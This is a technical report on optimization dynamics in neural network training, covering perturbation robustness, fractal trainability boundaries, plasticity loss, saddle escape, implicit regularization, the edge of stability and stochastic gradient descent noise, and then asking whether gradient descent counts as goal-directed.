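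When they made the copies at the very start, only the smallest network, LeNet, was stable. For the others, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although the networks at both ends were accurate. ResNet-20 gets about 92% of CIFAR-10 images right, for instance, while a mixture of two such networks could do no better than chance. All the networks became stable later on:

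| Network | Images | Becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | at the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | after 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | after 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | after 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | after 20% |

Copies made later have fewer steps to drift apart, and that alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length no matter when they were made, and the results did not change. The exact point at which a network becomes stable depends on whether error is measured on test images, as in the table, or on training images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tried.

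Two valleys may be connected even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of nearly constant error between networks trained from different starts, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between theirs too. The settings with low loss may therefore form one large, winding region. If so, changing the data order early in training moves a run to another part of that region without pushing it out.

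### Do repeated runs behave the same way?

Programmers usually control the randomness in training with a seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the data order. Training with many seeds shows how much outcomes vary when nobody interferes. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 runs of a small classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stopped rising after about 25 passes through the data, and final results near 90.5% were as common as results near 91.0%. The spread between runs didn't shrink after that, so longer training would probably not have brought them closer together.

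Even this small spread may exaggerate how much the networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that some pairs of networks trained with different seeds differed in accuracy by more than 1 percentage point on the same test images. It argues that these gaps come from the limited number of test images, and that the networks would be almost equally accurate on fresh images of the same kind. If that is right, training very reliably produces networks with about the same accuracy on new inputs.

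Equal accuracy still leaves room for different answers. Two classifiers that each get 90% of images right can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if they never fail on the same image. Researchers call this disagreement "churn", and *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that models with similar loss and accuracy can still differ significantly in this way. The experiments by Kwok and colleagues give indirect evidence of it. When they averaged the outputs of the original and disturbed ResNets, the combined accuracy was higher the more the two networks differed internally. Averaging helps only when the networks make partly different mistakes. (The pattern did not hold for a different type of image network that they trained further on a new task.)

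"The same behaviour on new inputs" is therefore an ambiguous target. Ordinary training runs reach the same accuracy from almost any seed, but they often give different answers to individual questions. A user who relies on a particular answer may care more about that answer than about average accuracy.

Even fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of how fast computers train models, found that training runs of a Go-playing program with the same seed differed considerably in how long they took to reach the required quality. The paper lists several possible causes in the computer system. One is that the result of adding many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. These differences are tiny, but Kwok and colleagues showed that even a tiny change to one weight can matter a lot at the start of a run.

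### Changing the gradient or the update rule's memory

Many update rules keep running averages of past gradients, which an experimenter can corrupt without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues list random noise in these averages among their disturbances but give no separate result for it. When they reversed the sign of a random 10% of the gradient in language models, so that some weights moved the wrong way, their measure of short-term disruption reached 219, compared with about 7 for weight noise and 5 for a jump in the step size. Performance took 113 steps to return to its earlier range after the sign reversal, while the other two disturbances caused no delay.

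That figure also shows how much the word "collapse" depends on the time allowed for recovery. The paper treats gradient reversal as its collapsing case, unlike the two milder disturbances. Under its working rule, a run has collapsed once performance has stayed more than two standard deviations below its earlier level for 100 steps. A run that needs 113 steps to recover could therefore be counted as collapsed before it recovers.

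Errors in the averages should fade quickly. Zhang and colleagues use an update rule whose average of past gradients keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so less than 1% of an error remains after 44 steps. A second average, of squared gradients, keeps 95%, so the same reduction takes 90 steps. Any changes made to the weights in the meantime remain.

Engineers sometimes erase this memory on purpose. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) cleared it every time they gave a language model a new task, because earlier work had found that this prevents instability. They also restarted the warm-up, so the first steps with an empty memory were small.

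The running averages are part of the mechanism that makes the adjustments, like the step size in the square-root program. Unlike the step size, they recover from errors, because each training step partly overwrites them.

### Changing the step size

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step size by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training, and then restored it. Their recovery times, which aren't broken down by model, show no delay after this change. But on a simulated two-legged runner, agents trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO collapsed after a single jump in step size and never recovered. Agents trained with two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, kept learning, although all three groups had earned similar rewards before the jump.

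A likely reason is where the training data come from. PPO learns only from what the current agent has just done. If the jump damages the agent, the agent collects poor experience, and the next updates have little useful data to learn from. SAC and TD3 also learn from a store of up to a million past experiences, most of which date from before the damage. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that PPO was more sensitive to noise in the agent's actions and to changes in the scale of the reward.

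When an agent gathers its own data, bad parameters also spoil the information needed to correct them, which cannot happen in the square-root program.

Language-model developers have run into such failures by accident. According to Zhang and colleagues, the training of Google's PaLM once diverged beyond recovery, so the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy.

### Step sizes at the edge of failure

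If someone raises the step size and leaves it there, whether the run still converges can depend on the new value in an intricate way. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein repeatedly trained a tiny network with different settings, such as the step size, and mapped which combinations worked. The border between success and failure was a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however far one zooms in, and the detail continued over more than ten powers of ten in scale.

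*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes the network in these experiments as having 16 hidden units and 272 parameters. A run counted as successful if the average of its last 20 losses was below its starting loss. This target set is very broad, but its boundary was still fractal. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* also found fractal-like boundaries for small versions of the type of network used in today's language models.

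Such a border can arise without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* proves results of this kind for a problem simple enough to analyse completely. The task is to find two numbers *u* and *v* whose product is a target *y*, with the loss ½(*uv* − *y*)². (The paper also covers lists of numbers.) For almost every start there is an exact critical step size, below which gradient descent finds a solution and above which it does not. With *s* = *u*² + *v*², it is the smaller of

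1/|*y*|  and  8 / (*s* + √(*s*² − 16*y*(*uv* − *y*)))

For *y* = 1 and a start at *u* = 3, *v* = 1, the critical step size is about 0.44. The solutions are all the pairs whose product is 1, and they all have zero loss. At that step size, starting points arbitrarily close to (3, 1) lead to solutions with any value of *u*² + *v*² between 2 and about 4.56, which range from (1, 1) to roughly (2.08, 0.48). Measuring the start more precisely does not make it possible to predict which solution the run will reach. The run is therefore dependable if the target is a low loss, even though it is chaotic if the target is one setting of the parameters.

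That changes when the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, as it often does in practice. The border between starting points that converge and those that diverge then becomes fractal, so near the border even whether training converges is unpredictable. The paper gives a bound on the step size below which gradient descent avoids this problem and converges from almost any given starting point. Below half that bound, it also converges to the nearest solution.

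### What does a fractal edge do to a basin?

A basin with a fractal edge is still well defined, because every starting point either leads to the target set or doesn't. Points well inside the basin can absorb a push. Near the edge, though, it is hard to predict a push's effect from its size. A tiny push might take the system out of the basin, while a slightly larger one in the same direction might leave it inside. The square-root program showed a mild form of this in the alternating bands between 15.87 and 22.41.

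The dimension of the edge measures how serious this is. A smooth curve on a flat surface has dimension 1, and a fractal curve has a dimension between 1 and 2. Suppose someone knows a starting point only to within a small error ε. The chance of predicting the wrong outcome is then roughly proportional to

ε^(2 − dimension of the edge)

If the edge is smooth, measuring the starting parameters ten times more precisely makes wrong predictions ten times rarer. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* estimates a dimension of 1.249 for its edge (after reducing the problem to two dimensions), so the same gain in precision makes them only about 5.6 times rarer. Sohl-Dickstein's maps show training settings instead of starting parameters, so the ragged edge there belongs to the set of workable update rules. Its dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across his experiments. At 1.98, ten times the precision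 would remove less than 5% of the wrong predictions.

The same patterns appear in a small but real image classifier. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* trained a three-layer network on two classes from CIFAR-10 for 5,000 steps. Up to a certain step size, the curvature of the loss at the end of training varied smoothly with step size, in the regime researchers call the edge of stability. Beyond that, it jumped unpredictably from one step size to the next. In another set of runs, with the penalty on large parameters, a map of the starting points that led to the best solutions, worse solutions and divergence had a fractal pattern. These maps cover one random slice through a high-dimensional space, and they don't show how often an ordinary run comes near a boundary between these outcomes.

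### Changing the task

The disturbances discussed so far don't change what the network has to learn. New data can, by changing the loss and with it the target set. Flint's idea of retargetability concerns whether a system remains an optimizing system after such a change. A neural network remains one at first, but after enough changes it learns less well than it used to, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

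*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known demonstration that a network can lose its ability to learn. The researchers turned the ImageNet photo collection into a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done equally well on all of them. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a far simpler model. This happened at every step size the researchers tried.

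In a second experiment, they trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100 images and added five more at a time, keeping the old ones. For comparison, they trained fresh networks on the same classes. The old network did better at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. The data and training algorithm were the same for both, so the gap came from the parameters that the old network had built up. The algorithm did not reach as good a result from those parameters as it did from a fresh random start, at least in the time allowed.

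The current value of *x* was the safest thing to disturb in the square-root program, but earlier training can do lasting damage to a neural network's parameters even when the algorithm that adjusts them is working correctly.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With suitable training algorithms, performance fell at each change and then recovered. With standard PPO, performance got worse and worse. PPO also failed without any disturbance. When the friction was constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every time.

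Some methods can reduce loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights let networks keep improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. The best method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. This deliberately disturbs the weights throughout training, and it makes training more robust. Several popular techniques, including the Adam update rule, made loss of plasticity worse. The model's architecture also matters. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, however deep they are.

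Language models show the effect too, but it is much smaller. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (not counting the table that turns words into numbers) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of each. After each round of eight languages, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which it had never seen, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, practice on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown began after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. Outdated averages in the update rule's memory could not have been the cause, because that memory started empty with each task.

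The decline started later in larger models, with diminishing returns. In the best-fitting formula, doubling the number of parameters makes the decline start about 1.8 times later. By that formula, a model with a billion parameters would start to decline at 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to where a separate study by Springer and colleagues found such models becoming harder to adapt. But this prediction is for a model three times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and several of their own models don't lie close to the fitted line.

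They then trained models of their three smallest sizes, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These also became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns. Sudden changes of task can therefore make the decline start sooner, but a long run on unchanging data is enough to cause it. The researchers looked for the cause in growing weights, inactive units and abnormal patterns of attention (the mechanism by which these models combine information from different words), but none of these explained the decline in every model.

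## What outcome does gradient descent tend towards?

The obvious answer is a low loss, since engineers set up training to reduce the loss, but Edouard Harris concluded in 2020 that the "true objective" of gradient descent is the size of the gradient. He reasoned that the update formula contains the gradient and not the loss itself, and that the parameters stop changing wherever the gradient is zero. This happens at minima, but also at maxima and at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Harris measured the gradient's size by G, the sum of the absolute values of its components, and pointed out that updates are larger when G is further from zero.

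Harris then proposed two definitions:

capability = long-run average of (value at step *t* − value at the start)

alignment = capability measured on the loss ÷ capability measured on G

A capability below zero is an improvement, because both the loss and G should fall. Harris compared two runs that start in different basins. The first ends at the lowest minimum and the second at a worse one. G falls to zero in both, so he counted them as equally capable by that standard. The first is better aligned with the engineer, who wanted a low loss and delegated the work to gradient descent. A third run, with a constant step size, is less capable because it circles the lowest minimum without reaching it. Harris accepted the odd consequence that adding neurons to a network makes gradient descent better aligned but does not systematically make it more capable.

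A commenter replied that it might be better to look for stable equilibria and call them that. Harris found the objection reasonable, but his answer addressed a different problem, which is that the alignment ratio has no unique value because one could rescale G without changing what minimizes it. A small example can test the commenter's point.

### Two valleys and a saddle

Take a loss with two parameters:

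L(*x*, *y*) = *x*²/2 + (*y*² − 1)²/4

It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the loss is zero, and a saddle between them at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.25. The gradient's two components are *x* and *y*³ − *y*. With a step size of 0.1, a run from (0, 0.1) goes as follows:

| Updates | *y* | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.237 |
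| 20 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.385 |
| 30 | 0.890 | 0.011 | 0.185 |
| 40 | 0.986 | 0.0002 | 0.028 |

The loss falls at every update, but the gradient almost quadruples before it shrinks. An algorithm that reduced the size of the gradient at each step would go the other way and end at the saddle, as it would from every start with *x* = 0 and *y* between −0.577 and 0.577. As Harris observed, G determines the size of each update, but the update moves the parameters towards a lower loss even when that makes G larger.

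The saddle and the minima respond differently to perturbation. A run that starts exactly at the saddle, (0, 0), stays there. But if someone changes *y* from 0 to 0.001, *y* grows by about 10% per update and reaches 0.99 after 90 updates. If a run has settled at the minimum (0, 1) and someone changes *y* to 0.5, *y* returns to 1. The saddle is therefore an unstable fixed point, so the commenter's notion, unlike Harris's, matches Flint's requirement of robustness.

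The alignment ratio also depends heavily on the starting point here. For the run in the table it is about 2.5, since the loss falls by 0.245 and G by 0.099. Starting at *y* = 0.001 raises it to 250, although the algorithm, the loss function and the final parameters are the same. The ratio is so high only because G was already tiny near the saddle.

### How reliably does gradient descent avoid saddles?

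Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, discuss the same function (less a constant) and prove a general theorem. It gives a zero probability that gradient descent converges to a particular saddle, under these conditions:

- The loss has continuous second derivatives.
- The gradient changes by at most *K* times the distance moved, for some constant *K*, and the step size is below 1/*K*.
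- The saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.
- The starting parameters are random, with a distribution that gives zero probability to any set of zero volume, such as a line in a plane.

In the example, the nearby starting points that lead into the saddle all have *y* = 0. They form a line, which has no area, so a random start has zero probability of landing on it. Near any strict saddle, the points that lead into it also form a set with no volume. The condition on the step size makes the update reversible, so tracing this set back through any number of updates still gives a set with no volume.

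Showing that a run reaches a minimum also requires showing that it converges. Lee and colleagues give sufficient conditions for convergence. One is that the critical points (where the gradient is zero) are isolated and that, for any given loss, the set of points at or below that loss is closed and bounded.

Strictly, the two-valley loss fails the second condition, because its curvature in the *y* direction, 3*y*² − 1, grows without limit. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to such cases. According to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017), the condition only needs to hold in a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. With a step size of 0.1, the strip with *y* between −1.9 and 1.9 is such a region, and *K* is about 9.8 there, just under the limit of 10. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*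 (2021) uses a version of the theorem that allows the step size to change during the run, and applies it to networks made only of linear layers.

The strictness condition matters too. For the loss *y*³ with a small step size, every run that starts slightly above zero converges to zero, even though the loss is lower for negative *y*. The loss has no curvature at zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

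The theorem also doesn't limit how long an escape takes. In the two-valley example, starting ten times closer to the line *y* = 0 adds only about 24 updates. But *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth loss with *d* parameters on which a run passes close to *d* saddles in turn. While the run is near one saddle, it also drifts closer to the path that leads into the next, so each delay is longer than the last by a constant factor. From a random start in a cube, gradient descent stays well away from every minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with *d*.

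Adding noise solves this problem. Du and colleagues show that if the algorithm gives the parameters a small random push whenever the gradient is small and it hasn't pushed them recently, it almost always gets near a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in *d*. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) found that escape without noise can take exponentially long even with two parameters. These slow cases show that, within a fixed number of steps, a run without noise can fail to reach a minimum that a run with noise would reach. The researchers built them to be worst cases, so they aren't evidence that ordinary networks get stuck.

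### The hidden effect of taking steps

Even if a training run avoids saddle points, the loss may not determine where it ends, because many parameter settings can have the same low loss. Which one the run reaches depends partly on the step size.

Gradient flow is the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Real updates leave its path slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that they stay closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

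modified loss = loss + (step size ÷ 4) × (length of the gradient)²

In the two-valley example, one update with a step size of 0.1 takes *x* from 1 to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow would take it to 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss. In general, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow after one update shrinks with the square of the step size for the original loss, and with the cube for the modified one.

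A version of Harris's quantity therefore does have an effect, but as a correction to the loss. Near the saddle in the example, the loss pushes *y* away from zero, and the correction pulls it back with only 5% of that strength. As a result, *y* grows by 10% per update instead of the 10.5% that gradient flow would give.

The training code doesn't calculate this penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which describes an experiment to recover the penalty's size, points out that it appears only when one compares an update with gradient flow. Comparing the update with the step size times the gradient shows no difference, because the two are equal by definition.

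The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the minima. Barrett and Dherin also stress that it doesn't help a run escape from a poor local minimum. It matters when a run can reach many equally good minima, as in the earlier problem of finding two numbers *u* and *v* whose product is 1. From the same start as before, *u* = 3 and *v* = 1, the step size changes the solution:

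| Step size | Final *u* | Final *v* | *u*² + *v*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinitely small | 2.85 | 0.35 | 8.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.36 | 7.93 |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 6.35 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

All four runs end with zero loss. Barrett and Dherin report the same trend for this kind of problem, in which larger steps lead to smaller parameters in flatter regions of the loss surface. In the two runs with the largest steps, the parameters jump back and forth across the line of solutions. Gradient flow on the modified loss could never do this, so the formula does not fully explain those two runs.

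In their experiments with image classifiers, larger step sizes went together with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. A larger step size also changes other things, so they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a strength they could set independently of the step size. This improved the test accuracy of a ResNet, which supports their view that the penalty itself is beneficial.

The hidden term depends on the update rule. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same formula for ordinary gradient descent before extending the method to random batches. For a single stochastic update, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) finds a penalty on the gradient of the current batch instead of the full gradient. With Adam and RMSProp, two popular rules that adjust the step for each parameter separately, the effect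 can reverse. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that their hidden term involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components (Harris's G, apart from a small adjustment) and typically hinders the reduction of that sum.

### Which minima can hold a run?

The step size also limits where a run can settle. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature *S* in some direction, each update multiplies the displacement from the minimum along that direction by about 1 − step size × *S*. If *S* is greater than 2 divided by the step size, this factor is below −1, so each update overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

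In the two-valley example, both minima have a curvature of 2 in the *y* direction, so they are stable only for step sizes below 1. At a step size of 1.1, *y* ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. In the *uv* problem, the curvature across the line of solutions is *u*² + *v*². The solution that gradient flow reaches has a curvature of 8.25, so a run with a step size above about 0.24 won't stay there, even though the gradient and loss are both zero.

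The curvature of a neural network's loss differs from direction to direction, and researchers call the largest value its sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during training, using the full dataset for every update to remove the noise from random batches. Sharpness rose to the threshold of 2 divided by the step size, then hovered at or just above it. The loss went up and down from one update to the next but still fell in the long run.

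In one experiment, gradient descent trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and each swing was larger than the last. About 215 updates later, the loss jumped. But the run did not diverge, and the loss soon began to fall again.

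They then tested whether the threshold was what limited the sharpness. Once a run had reached the edge of stability at a threshold of 200, they cut the step size to raise the threshold to 300. The sharpness started rising at once and levelled off at the new threshold. The loss function, network and data stayed the same, so the change in step size alone changed the level at which the sharpness settled.

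The effect is common but not universal. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically drops near the end of training. A small enough step size keeps sharpness below the threshold throughout, but it can make training much slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 updates at the stable step size instead of the 1,000 needed at a larger one. Adding momentum (a running sum of past updates) moves the threshold, and sharpness levels off at the new one.

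In the *uv* problem, the run with step size 0.3 ended with a curvature of 2.25, far below its threshold of 6.67. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such gaps are common in simple problems of this type, whereas neural networks finish just below the threshold. The paper constructs a simple function whose runs also end just below the threshold, and proves why they do.

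### Why doesn't the run diverge?

The usual analysis treats the loss near the current parameters as a bowl of fixed curvature, and in such a bowl the swings would grow forever. The explanation lies in how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Suppose the parameters are a distance *a* from the middle of a valley, along the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

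gradient in the middle + *a* × sharpness × (direction of the swing) + ½*a*² × (gradient of the sharpness)

The second term drives the swing and changes sign each time the parameters cross the valley, so it cancels out on average. The third term contains *a*², which is positive on both sides, so at every update it moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. This effect is stronger when the swings are larger.

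This creates a feedback loop in which high sharpness causes swings, the swings reduce the sharpness, and the swings then die down until the sharpness rises again. In his talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) says that gradient descent converges because "it keeps the curvature small", not because the curvature was small to begin with. He credits the explanation to a 2023 paper by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Nobody has yet explained why sharpness tends to rise in neural networks.

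The swings are often chaotic, especially when the curvature reaches the threshold in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up predicting each swing and looked for the path that the parameters follow on average. When one direction is at the threshold, this path, the central flow, moves according to

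rate of change = −step size × [gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The derivation requires the sharpness to stay at the threshold whenever the loss gradient alone would push it higher, and only one value of σ² satisfies this. With that value, the run follows the loss gradient with the part that would increase the sharpness removed. When several directions are at the threshold, the same approach gives a path that goes downhill on the loss while staying inside the region where no curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size.

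The loss along this average path never increases. The loss on a training chart is higher, because the parameters are usually on the sides of the valley, and it jumps around as the swings grow and shrink. The charted loss can therefore rise temporarily even while training makes steady progress along the valley floor.

To test the theory, Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting parameters. They trained six kinds of network, including a ResNet and a transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task. The two generally stayed close in parameter space, while ordinary gradient flow moved far away once the run reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. These tests are demanding because a wrong formula for σ² would send the predicted path steadily off course.

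In the same experiments, Barrett and Dherin's formula approximated gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. For typical networks trained on full batches, the limit on curvature therefore describes the step size's effect better than the gradient penalty does.

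The derivation of the central flow is not a rigorous proof, and calculating the flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks. The flow becomes less accurate with very large step sizes, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt changes of slope, such as those with the popular ReLU function. It is also usually less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error.

Cohen and colleagues extended the theory to RMSProp, which takes smaller steps when gradients are large. RMSProp also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equations, the path went into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. Moving towards lower curvature can therefore make the loss fall faster, although it has the opposite effect in plain gradient descent.

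### What random batches change

Most training runs use small random batches, which the theory of central flows doesn't cover. Noise from the batches moves the parameters across the valley before the full-data sharpness reaches 2 divided by the step size, so the sharpness levels off below this threshold. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for the gap, which widens with larger steps and smaller batches. It also reports Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does level off at the threshold.

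Noise also changes where a run spends its time. In the example from the start of this report, random batches make *w* wander between 2 and 3 around the minimum at 2.8. With a step size of 0.1, every update on the first training example leaves *w* between 2 and 2.8, and every update on the second leaves it between 2.8 and 3. *w* therefore spends half its time in each range, but the upper range is only a quarter as wide, so *w* is most concentrated above 2.8, even though its average is exactly 2.8. The gradients of the two examples differ less near 3 than near 2, so the noise is weaker there and moves *w* away less.

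Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, developed a general theory of this effect. They replaced the separate updates with continuous random motion and asked how likely each setting of the parameters is once the run has settled into a steady pattern. They then defined a potential Φ, which is low where the parameters are likely to be:

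probability ∝ exp(−Φ ÷ temperature), where temperature = step size ÷ (2 × batch size)

In this theory, training reduces the average of Φ minus the temperature times the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in several small image classifiers and found that it was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. They concluded that stochastic gradient descent on these networks minimizes something other than the loss, and that the most likely parameters are not at the minima of the loss. The difference grows as the step size increases and shrinks as the batch size increases.

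More surprisingly, they also claimed that with uneven noise and more than one parameter, the run can keep circulating along closed loops instead of jittering around a point, even after the probabilities have stopped changing. To look for such loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The parameters showed slow rhythms and stayed correlated over long periods, unlike purely random motion.

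This evidence is suggestive, but a slow drift along flat directions could produce similar patterns. The gradient still shrank by a factor of about three during the run, so the run may not have reached a steady state. Chaudhari and Soatto also illustrate the loops by using the two-valley function as Φ and adding a rotating force. When the force is strong enough, the motion circles the saddle instead of settling in a valley. But the field that replaces the loss gradient in this example has a rotating part, which no true gradient has. The example therefore shows what circulation would look like, but not that training on an actual loss produces it.

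The theory makes several assumptions, including that exactly one steady state exists. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) examines noise that is missing in some directions, as it is in neural networks. It proves that at least one steady state exists, but shows convergence to a unique one only for a version of the algorithm with extra noise in every direction. The theory's continuous approximation is another weakness. Cohen and colleagues note that such models become gradient flow as the batch grows to include all the data, which describes training poorly at the edge of stability.

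Later work supports parts of this account in special cases. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) studies networks whose output doesn't change when all their weights are scaled up together. It proves, under several assumptions, that the steady state minimizes a free energy, a combination of energy and entropy like the one in Chaudhari and Soatto's theory. Its temperature depends on the step size and, in some settings, on the penalty on large weights.

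In networks made only of linear layers, the outcome depends on whether the training answers contain random errors. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that stochastic and ordinary gradient descent have similar end points without such errors. When there are errors, the parameters spread over a range of values, although the paper suggests that even these runs might eventually settle. This analysis assumes no circulation. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent can circulate after the loss has levelled off. It adds that most rigorous results still depend on the continuous approximation, and that exact results have only recently become available for a simple kind of linear network.

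### What does the target set depend on?

The loss function determines which parameters count as good solutions, but the rest of the training process affects which of them a run can reach and stay at. For gradient descent on the full dataset, the best available description of the target set is the low-loss parameters whose sharpness is no higher than about 2 divided by the step size. Changing the step size changes that set even if the loss function stays the same, and switching to Adam or adding momentum changes the stability condition.

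With random batches, the target is better described as a range of settings where the parameters spend most of their time. The width and location of that range depend on the step size, the batch size and how much the gradients differ between training examples. If one setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero there, so a run that reaches it stops moving. If the curvature is also low enough for the parameters to return after a small push, stochastic gradient descent can settle there just as ordinary gradient descent does. In the example with *w*, no value fits both training examples, so the target is a range around 2.8 instead of the minimum itself.

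## What distinguishes gradient descent from a ball rolling downhill?

A ball rolling down a gentle slope through something as thick as syrup moves at a speed proportional to the steepness. It therefore follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The ball and the algorithm both return to a low point after a push, so both meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system. When a commenter asked about a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, Flint agreed that it would count too, although a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles. He accepted that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency.

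Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have proposed further conditions to distinguish goal-directed systems from balls and pendulums. Gradient descent counts as goal-directed under several of these conditions, but for different reasons, and some apply only to certain training algorithms.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, which reduces the gap between the current state and a desired one.

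*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour using this idea. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, but a clock's is not, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the object's current distance from the goal controls what it does next.

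Rosenblueth and colleagues count only active behavior as purposeful, which rules out the ball because it is passive. A computer running gradient descent is active because its energy comes from a battery or power supply, not from the training data. But the source of energy is a poor test of purpose. Their scheme classes a soaring bird as passive because the energy stays in the air, so it implies that a bird soaring back to its nest has no purpose in doing so.

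Gradient descent fits the feedback condition well. On every pass, the square-root program computes the error *x*² − 2, the difference between the square of its estimate and the number it should equal, and the sign of this error determines the direction of the correction. With a squared-error loss, a neural network's gradient likewise contains the difference between the model's output and the right answer. The errors need not disappear. In the earlier example with one parameter *w*, training tends towards *w* = 2.8, where the output is 0.8 too high on the first example and 0.4 too low on the second. The two corrections cancel because the second example's input is 2, which doubles the effect of its error.

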